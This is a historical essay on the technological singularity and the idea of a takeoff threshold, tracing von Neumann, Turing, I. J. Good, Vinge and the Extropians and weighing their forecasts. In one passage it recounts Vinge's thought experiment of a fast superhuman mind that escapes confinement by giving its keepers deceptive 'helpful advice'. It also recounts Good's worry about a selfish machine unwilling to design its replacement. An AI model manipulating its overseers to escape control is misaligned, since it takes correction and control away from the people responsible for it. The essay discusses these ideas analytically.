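# The technological singularity and the takeoff threshold in early futurist thought

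## Where the word came from and who took it up

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones. Most people who write about it expect progress after that point to run much faster than humans can follow, because the new minds would be doing the inventing. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, first used the word in print in this sense in 1983. Over the next two decades a loose circle of programmers, economists, philosophers and engineers argued about the idea, many of them on an email list called Extropians. They disagreed about what would trigger the singularity, how long it would take, which technologies had to exist first, and whether anyone could say anything useful about the world afterward. The idea predates the name, and several of its parts date from the first years of electronic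 computing.

### A borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops giving a sensible value. For example, 1/x is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. Equations in physics can fail in the same way. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* explains that, in theory, all of a black hole's mass is squeezed into an infinitesimal volume, where gravity approaches infinity and the equations no longer give meaningful results. A black hole also hides its centre, since no signal from inside can reach an observer outside.

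The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* traces the earliest use it records to *Omni* magazine in January 1983, where Vinge compared the change that would follow greater intelligences to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He meant that the future beyond that change would be impenetrable. As a novelist, he complained that he could no longer write a believable story set more than a century ahead. The passage doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

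Readers with mathematical training tend to take the word in its mathematical sense. In *Better word than "singularity"*, the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton (2008) objected to the term because Vinge had described neither a break at a single point nor a curve going to infinity. Steady exponential growth has no singularity in the strict sense. A quantity that doubles every two years is still finite on every date, and to reach infinity by a fixed date, its doubling time has to shrink. A reader named Andreas Ehn replied to Templeton with a case in which it would. In his example, machines as intelligent as people take two years to double the speed of computers, then run on the faster computers and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to four years, when computing speed becomes infinite unless physics intervenes,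 which Ehn admitted was a big "unless".

### Ulam's report of von Neumann

The word had appeared once before in something like this sense. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing human life. Ulam wrote that the acceleration seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

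People have relied heavily on that one sentence. Ulam put quotation marks around the remark just before it, in which von Neumann worried that people might one day lose their curiosity about science, but not around the sentence about the singularity. He also did not say which of the two men chose the word. When Ulam (1957) sent a first draft to Robert Oppenheimer that December, he described it as "written in haste". The safest reading is therefore that the two men talked about accelerating technology and that Ulam summed up the talk in this phrase a few years later. Vinge (1993) claimed slightly more than the memoir supports when he wrote in *Technological Singularity* that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity".

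"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, and both men knew it. Near zero, the function 1/x grows without limit. Near an essential singularity, a function behaves far more erratically: in any neighbourhood of the point, however small, it comes as close as you like to every possible value. If Ulam meant the phrase technically, it suggests a loss of predictability, which is closer to Vinge's black hole than to a steeply rising graph. But he may have meant "essential" only in the sense of "fundamental". Elsewhere in the memoir he described von Neumann's way of forecasting politics from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the extension of a function beyond the region where it was first known. Analytic continuation cannot assign a value at an essential singularity, though Ulam did not connect the two remarks.

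The sentence describes acceleration but gives no mechanism, and it mentions neither thinking machines nor a takeoff threshold. Vinge noticed this too. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered the creation of a superhuman mind essential to the singularity.

### Critical size

Von Neumann described a threshold elsewhere, in his work on machines that build machines. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951), the published version of a lecture he gave in September 1948, closes with the claim that complication tends to decay below a certain minimum level and can sustain itself, or even increase, above it. He gave the argument at greater length in lectures in Illinois in December 1949, which his colleague Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death and which appeared in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

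He began from a contradiction between how machines and living things reproduce. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must apparently contain a full description of it plus rules for assembling it, so complication should fall with each generation. Yet living things reproduce without losing complexity, and their descendants have become more elaborate over evolutionary time.

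His answer was a design on paper. It assumed a container in which a dozen or so kinds of simple part float about in unlimited numbers. Machine A can build any machine from a description of it, and machine B can copy a description. A controller, C, first has B make two copies of the description, then has A build the described machine, using up one copy. C then ties the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts both loose. When given a description of A, B and C together, the trio produces a second trio carrying its own description, so the whole system can reproduce itself even though no single part can.

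Von Neumann concluded from this that there is a critical size below which synthesis is "degenerative" and above which it "can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and capable than itself. He guessed that the minimum number of parts was in the millions but admitted he had no good estimate.

Von Neumann's critical size is the clearest threshold in the literature before the 1960s, and he already used the word "explosive." But his construction only shows a machine making its equal, which is less than he concluded. For the offspring to be more complicated than the parent, someone must write the extra complication into the description it is built from, or the description must change at random, and von Neumann noted that most random changes would be lethal. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, therefore takes the critical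 size to be the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection. The chapter *From Idea to Reality*, on the history of self-reproducing machines, credits him with a larger ambition, that successive generations should perform ever more complex operations until they could solve difficult problems. On either reading, no machine in the scheme examines its own design and thinks of a better one.

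Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, applied the idea of a critical size to minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. He granted that an idea put into a machine might produce a brief response and then die away, like the disturbance a neutron causes in an atomic pile that is too small. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

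Turing gave no formula, but one is easy to derive. If each idea prompts k further ideas on average, a single idea eventually leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ + … ideas, including itself. For k below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − k), which gives 2 ideas when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. At k = 1 the sum has no finite value. This is 1/x again, where x is the distance from the threshold. The critical point is such an attractive image because, near it, a tiny improvement in the mind greatly increases the number of ideas that result.

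The comparison is limited because, on Turing's own account, supercritical people already exist, and they have not set off runaway growth in intelligence. Their ideas multiply but leave the brain that produced them largely unchanged. Turing presented the passage modestly, placing it among "recitations tending to produce belief". He went further in a 1951 talk, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. There he thought it probable that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

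### Good's explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the missing feedback loop. Where von Neumann had counted parts and Turing ideas, Good measured the ability to design machines, which a machine could use to change itself, or at least its successor.

Good developed this idea in stages. In a 1951 remark in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, he placed the threshold between a machine inferior to man and one superior to him at the point where the machine could do its own programming. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, described a takeoff threshold without using the term. He wrote that once a machine was "good enough", people could set it to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur.

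In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the potential of a human baby to cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton to cost only a few per cent more than that. Its makers would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then develop "explosively", by which he meant far faster than ever before.

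The same essay contains several doubts that later admirers tend to leave out. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so Good suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. A brain with too many neurons might have organisational problems it could not overcome, as companies and countries can. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, in which case the hope of an explosion would rest on specially bred human geniuses, though Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. An editor of the volume added that even an excellent artificial intelligence might be unable to solve some problems for a very long time.

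The famous version of the idea appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), whose central passage Vinge later quoted. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

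The first three steps are nearly true by definition, but the fourth is not, because a machine's ability to design a better one does not settle how much better it will be or how hard the next improvement will be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor manages 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, as Good said it would, but the series levels off about a fifth above where it started. An explosion needs the gains to hold up from one generation to the next, and Good wrote "unquestionably" instead of arguing that they would. In 1965 he also set the bar higher than necessary. A machine can start the loop if it is good enough at design, as he had said in 1959, without surpassing everybody at everything.

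In his 1962 essay, Good guessed a date of 1978, "for what it is worth", and in the later paper he thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Both forecasts failed, which counts against his sense of timing but does not weaken his conditional argument about what such a machine would do once built. His hunch that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks much better in 2026 than his dates do.

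### Takeoff

The later circle talked about "takeoff" as often as about explosions. A takeoff is the period when progress shifts from a human pace to a much faster, self-driven one. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, while a soft takeoff lasts years, decades or even a century.

The word has two plausible sources, and the evidence does not settle which is right. The American economist W. W. Rostow, in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), used "take-off" for the two or three decades in which a country's growth becomes self-sustaining, which closely resembles a self-driven run of machine improvement. The plainer source is aviation. Templeton understood the word this way in 2008, when he proposed replacing "the Singularity" with "The Takeoff", meaning a departure from the ground with a sudden acceleration. But he noted that students of the subject already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs,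 so his understanding does not establish the word's origin. Rostow's term was also a flying metaphor, so a writer could have had both sources in mind or not thought about the matter at all.

"Takeoff threshold" is a convenient label rather than an established phrase of the period. It means the level of capability past which improvement leads to further improvement without more human effort. Early writers used "threshold" for this idea in some places and "takeoff" in others, and one of them, Dan Clemmensen, defined the Singularity itself as such a threshold.

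### The Extropians and their neighbours

Most of the people who took up Vinge's word were transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Max More, a British-born philosopher, and a friend who wrote as Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, and their readers became the Extropians. An email list followed in 1991 and soon mattered more than the magazine. Its early subscribers agreed to keep their messages private, and the public archive begins only in 1996, which is one reason nobody can say with confidence who first used a given term or argument there.

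Many Extropians also followed the Foresight Institute, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded in 1986 to prepare the public for molecular nanotechnology, meaning manufacture with atomic precision. Drexler's proposal centers on the assembler, a programmable machine of molecular size that would build objects by positioning reactive molecules one at a time. Since an assembler could build nearly anything, it could build another assembler, which makes it a molecular-scale version of von Neumann's constructing automaton.

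Two other terms came up often. Uploading means copying a particular person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the mind runs there. Its best-known advocate was the roboticist Hans Moravec. Intelligence amplification, or IA, means raising existing people's intelligence through better interfaces and networks or through drugs, surgery or genes. Vinge described a familiar, mild form in 1993 when he remarked that someone with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence.

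The *Journal of Transhumanism*, a peer-reviewed online journal, published longer papers from 1998. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, started a separate list called SL4 for people who wanted to discuss the Singularity without first defending it to newcomers. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on his scale of how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly.

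As the word spread, its meaning loosened. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in which the Singularity arrives when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms us. Stiegler credited Vinge, but his definition leaves out superhuman minds and is close to the conversation that Ulam reported. By 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was treating excited talk of the Singularity as the symptom of an illness. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase the SF Encyclopedia repeats. The Australian writer Damien Broderick took the idea seriously. He wrote a book about it, *The Spike* (1997), and expected the upheaval around 2050, or perhaps 2030.

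In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson thought that discussion of the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one claim properly, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and for two weeks that September anyone could join the argument on the Extropians list. The invitations show fairly well who belonged to the circle and who was at its edges. Hanson invited Drexler, Moravec, More, Clemmensen, Broderick and Yudkowsky, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the artificial-intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky. He also wrote to outsiders who might push back, among them the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, and Gunther Stent, who had predicted that progress was coming to an end. He wrote to I. J. Good, then 81, as well.

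## Vinge: the creation of minds greater than human

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and had been selling science fiction since 1964. From 1983 onward he maintained that if people build minds as good as their own, better minds will soon follow, and humans will no longer decide the course of history. Over time he changed his mind about which technology would produce such minds first, and he gave more attention to the possibility that none would.

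### The novelist's problem

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, a few months before it appeared in print in the January 1983 *Omni* column. In a 2001 account that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, he recalled thinking that a human-equivalent machine would very soon make things very different. The "creative impetus" would no longer come from people, who therefore could not know where it would lead.

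Vinge wrote the column, about 900 words long, partly to complain as a science fiction writer. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out what technology will really do, and doing so honestly now led them to greater-than-human minds that they could not portray. Vinge thought this had already made it impossible to write realistically about an interstellar future. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold technology back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

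Vinge thought that science-fiction writers' difficulty in imagining the future was an early symptom of a problem other people would meet later. The difficulty is weak evidence about technology, though, since writers may fail to imagine a future for many reasons.

His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) built a plot around this difficulty. Its characters emerge onto an empty Earth after millions of years in stasis fields, where no time passes. The rest of humanity vanished in the twenty-third century, and the survivors argue over whether a war or an alien attack killed everyone, or whether humanity became something greater and left. One of them, who entered stasis later than the others, remembers people working with their minds linked to one another and to their machines, which favours the last explanation. Vinge never shows the event or confirms what it was, but the superhuman minds in this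 version seem to grow out of human ones, without a separately built machine taking over.

### Four routes and one hardware curve

Vinge set out his position at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA symposium that March. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after that. He named four ways this could happen. Researchers might build computers that were "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

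He counted the number of routes as a reason for confidence. Speaking to builders of practical AI systems seventeen years later, Vinge (2010) still called their breadth one of the strongest arguments for the Singularity. The argument's strength depends on how independent the routes are. If each of the four has an even chance and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 per cent. If all four depended on one shared condition with an even chance of holding, and nothing else could stop them, the chance would be 50 per cent. Vinge's routes lie somewhere between these cases, because he said that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware; only the fourth, biology, could go ahead without it.

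Vinge also based his dates on hardware, extending the steady curve that computer performance had followed for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge named specific years. He said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based his account of expert opinion on a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A more optimistic minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case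 the machines could be short by a factor of ten billion.

The optimists' factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings, and the pessimists' factor of ten billion takes about 33. If computing power doubles every two years, the optimists' machine arrives around 2012 and the pessimists' around 2058.

Vinge's range fits Moravec's estimate closely, but perhaps leaves too little time for developing the software. Moravec was estimating when the hardware would be powerful enough, and Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts. He also thought it likely that self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was "substantially more powerful" than a brain. If Moravec's later dates were right, adding time for the software would push the event well past 2030.

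Vinge was less precise in Kelly's *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview that Elon University dates to 1995. He said that the singularity would happen within fifty years, or by about 2045, if his ideas about it were true. He was explaining how far ahead he would go if offered a return ticket through time, so he may have chosen the figure only as a comfortable margin.

### Why progress would speed up

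Vinge argued that the change would be fast by comparing three ways of solving problems. Animal species can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows. The world acts as its own simulator, because variations are tested by which animals survive. Humans can run the trial in their heads, for example by imagining whether a branch will hold their weight, and can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would put the world in a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

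The next step in Vinge's argument resembles Good's from 1965. Faster progress would include progress in making minds, so even more intelligent entities would appear even sooner. Vinge expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", perhaps in the blink of an eye. He thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, and he imagined one of them protesting that all the earlier models had been catatonic and the team had only been adjusting some parameters. He said he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two later, or even a day or two.

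In September 1998, Hanson disputed the link between simulation speed and progress in a discussion on the Extropians list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He pointed out that human progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains kept running at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter, and that simulation might only start to affect progress above some threshold.

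Finney's reply defends the claim by explaining why the effect had not yet appeared, but it gives no way to tell how much computing power would be enough. The argument has another gap, because imagining a result is only part of discovering it. A chemist with a perfect simulator can skip the laboratory, but one whose simulator has unknown errors still has to run the experiment, and the reaction takes just as long even if the chemist thinks a thousand times faster.

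### A faster mind and a better one

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind while arguing about whether people could confine one. Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their output before using it. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house with only limited data access to the outside, under masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have more than 2,700 years to think for each day that passed for the masters, and would eventually devise "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

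The prisoner has an ordinary human mind running at high speed, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Strong superhumanity would involve thinking better as well as faster. Vinge couldn't say exactly what it would be like, so he illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived a thousand years as a dog, would understand anything that a human does. He plainly expected the answer to be no, but added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

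He complained that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, and he thought the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the Singularity. In 1998 he applied the distinction to uploading, writing in the posts by Finney and colleagues that a copied human brain running on a fast computer would be only weakly superhuman. Outsiders would still face something superhuman, but the people inside "would not become much greater within themselves", and even if they were immortal, they would stay within the limits of the original blueprint.

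The dog example also raises a problem for Vinge's own argument about speed. That argument concerns how fast a mind can run its simulations, and speed alone gives only weak superhumanity. The claim that people could not understand what came next depends on strong superhumanity. Vinge compared this to the gap between dogs and humans but did not explain how anyone would cross it. One answer is that humans, unlike dogs, can already study minds and design machines. A speeded-up human engineer could therefore spend the extra centuries rewiring minds, and weak superhumanity would lead to the strong kind. That is plausible, but it assumes that human-level thinkers could solve the rewiring problem given enough time.

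### What would come first

Vinge expected visible signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, bringing the true technological unemployment that people had long predicted. In 1993, symbolic mathematics programs and computer-aided design already did much of the drudgery, and he thought a shrinking, increasingly elite fraction of humanity was doing the truly productive work. He also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, an idea could take decades to reach the general culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed to him more like eighteen months. He acknowledged that he might just be getting old and losing his imagination.

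Vinge was more careful about jobs when he replied to the commentators Hanson had gathered in 1998. The sign he looked for there was persistent unemployment, rather than work moving from one sector to another. He also proposed looking for an end to crippling shortages of scientists and engineers at the most effective research organisations, which an outsider could check more directly. If machines were doing research, a laboratory would no longer have to wait for people to finish their doctorates.

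In 1993 Vinge described what he would expect to see if the Singularity was not coming. If brains were far more powerful than most people thought, or if the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right, the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Each generation of chips is more complicated than the last, and engineers could not keep up the pace without software that automated more of the design work. People would own very powerful hardware, with impressive sound and pictures, but nothing would ever "wake up". It would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress, much as Gunther Stent had predicted.

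### Competition

Vinge thought that if minds greater than human could be created, they would be. He wrote that even if every government understood and feared the danger, work towards them would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbids an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. He used the same reasoning against building strict rules of conduct into a machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, and competitors would prefer the more able model.

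This argument about incentives is persuasive as long as the rivals expect to gain from winning. It is weaker when they believe they will all lose no matter who wins, and can also check on one another. Vinge cited no case in which countries had tried and failed to hold a technology back, and he did not consider how rivals might verify a ban. He wrote that people start the process and can set its initial conditions, as a small disturbance decides how an avalanche begins, but he admitted that perhaps nobody would know which way to push.

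Vinge came to distrust appeals to inevitability, at least when they promised something good. In 1998, Yudkowsky told him that the Singularity was both desirable and almost certain. Vinge admitted he found this appealing, but observed that many of history's most successful ideologies had gained from making the same two claims, whether or not they were true. His own view had always been gloomier. He thought the physical extinction of the human race was possible and might not even be the most frightening outcome.

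In the same replies, he described how competition could end. Two states have secret military programs, and each believes that the first to reach superhuman intelligence wins for good. Each spies on the other with ever better tools. In the last few hours of the race, both sides take enormous risks, and he thought that might be an extinction event.

### The restatement of 1998

By the time of Hanson's debate, people used "singularity" in so many ways that Vinge reduced his definition to two claims: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and once it existed, it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He left out the end of the human era, the runaway and the dates. He also left out very rapid change, because he considered it a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

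On 16 September he posted a simple classification, which appears in the selection by Finney and colleagues. Either the singularity doesn't happen, or nobody can recognise it; or there is a hard takeoff; or there is a soft takeoff. Many different mechanisms could lead to each. He then ranked the outcomes as he would bet on them that week, while calling the exercise "really foolish":

1. a very hard takeoff, with fine-grained distribution;
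2. no singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
3. intelligence amplification, tied with a "Metaman" scenario.

"Fine-grained distribution" means very large numbers of small processors, built into ordinary objects and connected to one another. Vinge said he had been very impressed since 1993 by how such systems were evolving. The "Metaman" scenario, named after a 1993 book by Gregory Stock, treats humanity and its machines as one organism that gradually becomes superhuman. Vinge expected that takeoff to be very gentle, and he recalled someone at a 1982 AI conference who thought it had happened centuries ago.

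Vinge's ranking is odd in two respects. He put the most violent outcome first, followed by no singularity at all, with the gradual paths below both. He gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how far apart he placed them. He also gave no separate entry to a superhuman program built in a laboratory, which is how most people picture the singularity. A few lines earlier he had noted that AI carried a high possibility of a hard takeoff, but he ranked the network of small devices as most likely.

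Hanson had wanted one specific argument to test, and he gave up the same morning. As far as he could see, Vinge's "singularity" meant only that big changes would come when there were superhumans, and Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing and speed were undefended and not part of the concept. The complaint is fair with regard to speed, because the simulation argument of 1993 gave a reason to expect faster progress but no reason to expect weeks rather than decades.

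### The case that nothing happens

Vinge took his second-ranked outcome seriously and proposed a law that could account for it. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that there would be no thinking machines, and had the analyst cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Under the Counterpoint, the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware.

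If the effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of hardware power, exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in useful results, with no runaway. For example, if hardware power H starts at 1 and doubles every two years, then after t years H = 2^(t/2), and its base-2 logarithm is t/2. Hardware power would grow about a thousandfold in twenty years, while the effectiveness of software would rise by the same amount every two years. Doubling the effectiveness of a program that uses a computer of power 1,000 would require a computer of power 1,000,000. Vinge stressed that he was not asserting that this relationship is true, and that he had not even said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

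Vinge proposed judging whether the Singularity was coming by how people built large systems. He would bet on the Counterpoint if they kept using deterministic engineering, specifying every part in advance, but if they began to get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic, biological methods, the Singularity was probably on its way. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in terms borrowed from animals. He thought people would accept unpredictable systems even where lives were at stake, as they had long accepted unpredictability in working animals.

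He returned to the subject in two later talks. In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, given to systems programmers, he called the stagnant future "Legacy Software Forever", in which programmers choose between digging through old code and reinventing what it already does. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, he described how the decline would happen. Ever larger software projects fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Customers then lose interest in faster chips that nobody can put to use, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law stops without reaching a physical limit. Materials research stagnates for lack of new computers to support it. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stall. People come to call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and in 2040 elderly nerds wander around old people's homes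 asking where the Singularity is.

That explanation is better than the one he gave in 1993 because it includes the market. Hardware progress costs money, and the money comes from buyers who can use the product.

Vinge then described three long-term futures without a Singularity. In one, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns and perhaps ends in a war that lasts a single afternoon. In another, a smaller and richer population enjoys a long golden age. In the last, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, which he feared was much more plausible than the golden age. He advised settling space so that one disaster could not reach everybody. In a note for anyone who found the slides out of context, he said he still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

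### A takeoff within hours

Vinge had ranked a fast transition first, but he never wanted it. In 1998 he wrote that a slow transition would be far safer and that he hoped for one. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he estimated that a soft takeoff would last years, and said people might not even agree on when it started and finished. A hard takeoff might last less than a hundred hours and arrive "without obvious precursors". He could find reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, but he compared a hard one to a natural disaster. He thought it might be beyond any rational planning and might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment.

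He described that experiment in *Signs of the singularity* (2008), an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. According to passages in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he thought a research group might be exploring the possible settings of its general theory when one trial finally got things right, and the result would transform the world "in just a matter of hours". The essay covers five scenarios, any of which he thought could happen by 2030. Four are the routes from 1993, and the fifth is the network of embedded processors, by then called "Digital Gaia".

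Vinge gave two reasons for thinking hours might be enough. One was Slammer, a computer worm that infected most of the vulnerable machines on the Internet within about ten minutes in January 2003. The other was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom, since early humans could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals.

Slammer does show that a program can spread across the world's networks before anyone reacts. But the worm was a small, fixed program that did not improve as it spread, so it is evidence of how fast a mind could copy itself and little evidence of how fast it could improve. The comparison with early humans concerns improvement, but it gives only the ratio between two speeds, not a duration. Our species was quick by the standards of evolution and still existed for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone took up farming. An estimate of hours requires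 an assumption about how many times faster than people the new minds would be, and neither example provides that number.

Two years later, in 2010, Vinge told an audience that the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a closer precedent for what was coming than the rise of humans. He suggested that as much variety could appear in decades as had appeared over millions of years in the Cambrian. Many kinds of new mind would emerge together, unless the first ones blocked the rest. Decades is much longer than the hundred hours of a hard takeoff, but he didn't withdraw that scenario.

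### The forecast in late 2026

Vinge's 1993 paper gave a range of 2005 to 2030 for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In 2010 he said the world was on schedule and kept that range, of which a little over four years remain as of October 2026. The paper also said that such intelligence would arrive within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, a year before Vinge died, and no such intelligence had arrived.

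Processor clock speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, roughly when Vinge had said hardware progress might level off, but the cause was overheating in faster chips, not the one he had feared. Total computing power kept growing because manufacturers put more and more processors to work side by side. In 2007 he worried that the customers for this hardware would disappear, but training neural networks came to use almost as much computing power as anyone could buy.

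His test for software has held up best. The developers of the leading AI systems of 2026 set up a training process for a neural network, let it run, and then have to test the result to find out what it can do. That is close to the biological approach he told people to watch for. His timing was also good. He had guessed ten to fifteen years from 1998, and in 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a margin that converted much of the field. Murphy's Counterpoint remains relevant, however, because each further cut in a language model's error requires multiplying the computing power, which is roughly the relation he described. Whether small cuts in error can make a model much more useful depends on the measure of effectiveness, which he never supplied.

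Automation has also reached higher-level jobs, as he expected. AI systems now write programs, draft professional documents and prove mathematical results. But the two stricter signs he named in 1998 are missing, since lasting unemployment has not spread across the economy and AI companies still compete hard for human researchers. Nobody can check his claim about the spread of ideas, for which he offered only an impression.

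Vinge was less successful at predicting the route to superhuman intelligence. Laboratory AI has gone furthest, while the embedded networks he ranked first in 1998 have not become intelligent. Laboratory AI has also advanced in public, over successive generations of models, which so far looks more like the early part of a soft takeoff. That doesn't rule out a hard takeoff, which Vinge expected to come without obvious warning.

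## A threshold after which progress sustains itself

Vinge thought a takeoff might last only hours, but his arguments gave no reason to expect hours rather than decades. Two essays from 1996 tried to supply a reason by proposing a takeoff threshold, after which human speed no longer limits progress. Dan Clemmensen, a regular contributor to the Extropians list, expected a person working with a network of computers to cross the threshold. Yudkowsky, then seventeen, came to expect that a program that rewrites its own code would cross it.

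### Printing, computers and one more threshold

In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) thought that ordinary technical progress grew exponentially because more people contributed to it over time, each spent less time on necessities, and better tools made it easier to build still better ones. He thought progress occasionally crossed a threshold that raised the growth rate itself. His two examples were printing with movable type and the computer. The singularity would differ from both because it would produce the equivalent of more thresholds "in very rapid succession".

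The difference is easiest to see on a logarithmic graph, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. Printing and the computer would each bend the line upward, with a long straight stretch after each bend. After the singularity, the bends would come so close together that no straight stretch would remain. Clemmensen called this curve "hyper-exponential". He conceded that it was not a mathematical singularity, but expected progress to become so fast that nobody would notice the difference.

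Clemmensen offered the curve only as an analogy, and the historical evidence for it is weak. He gave no growth rates for the periods before and after printing or the computer. Living standards in Europe rose only slowly for about three centuries after Gutenberg, so any effect of printing on growth took a long time to appear, and Hanson denied in 1998 that computers had yet done much to speed up progress. Even if both inventions did raise the growth rate, neither led to a series of further thresholds. Clemmensen needed a mechanism to explain how that could happen, and like Good he proposed a designer that can redesign itself.

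He defined intelligence as "technical creativity" and placed the threshold at a technology-based entity modestly more intelligent, in that sense, than the most intelligent human. This threshold is lower than the one Good set in 1965 but higher than Good's 1959 threshold, which required only a machine that was good enough at design.

### The candidates

Clemmensen reviewed the technologies that others expected to cause the singularity. In nanotechnology, the critical step was the first assembler, since forty rounds of copying would turn one into about a trillion. He thought that if assemblers came first, they would cause the singularity by producing enormous amounts of computing power before anyone had time to use them for gene probes or neural implants.

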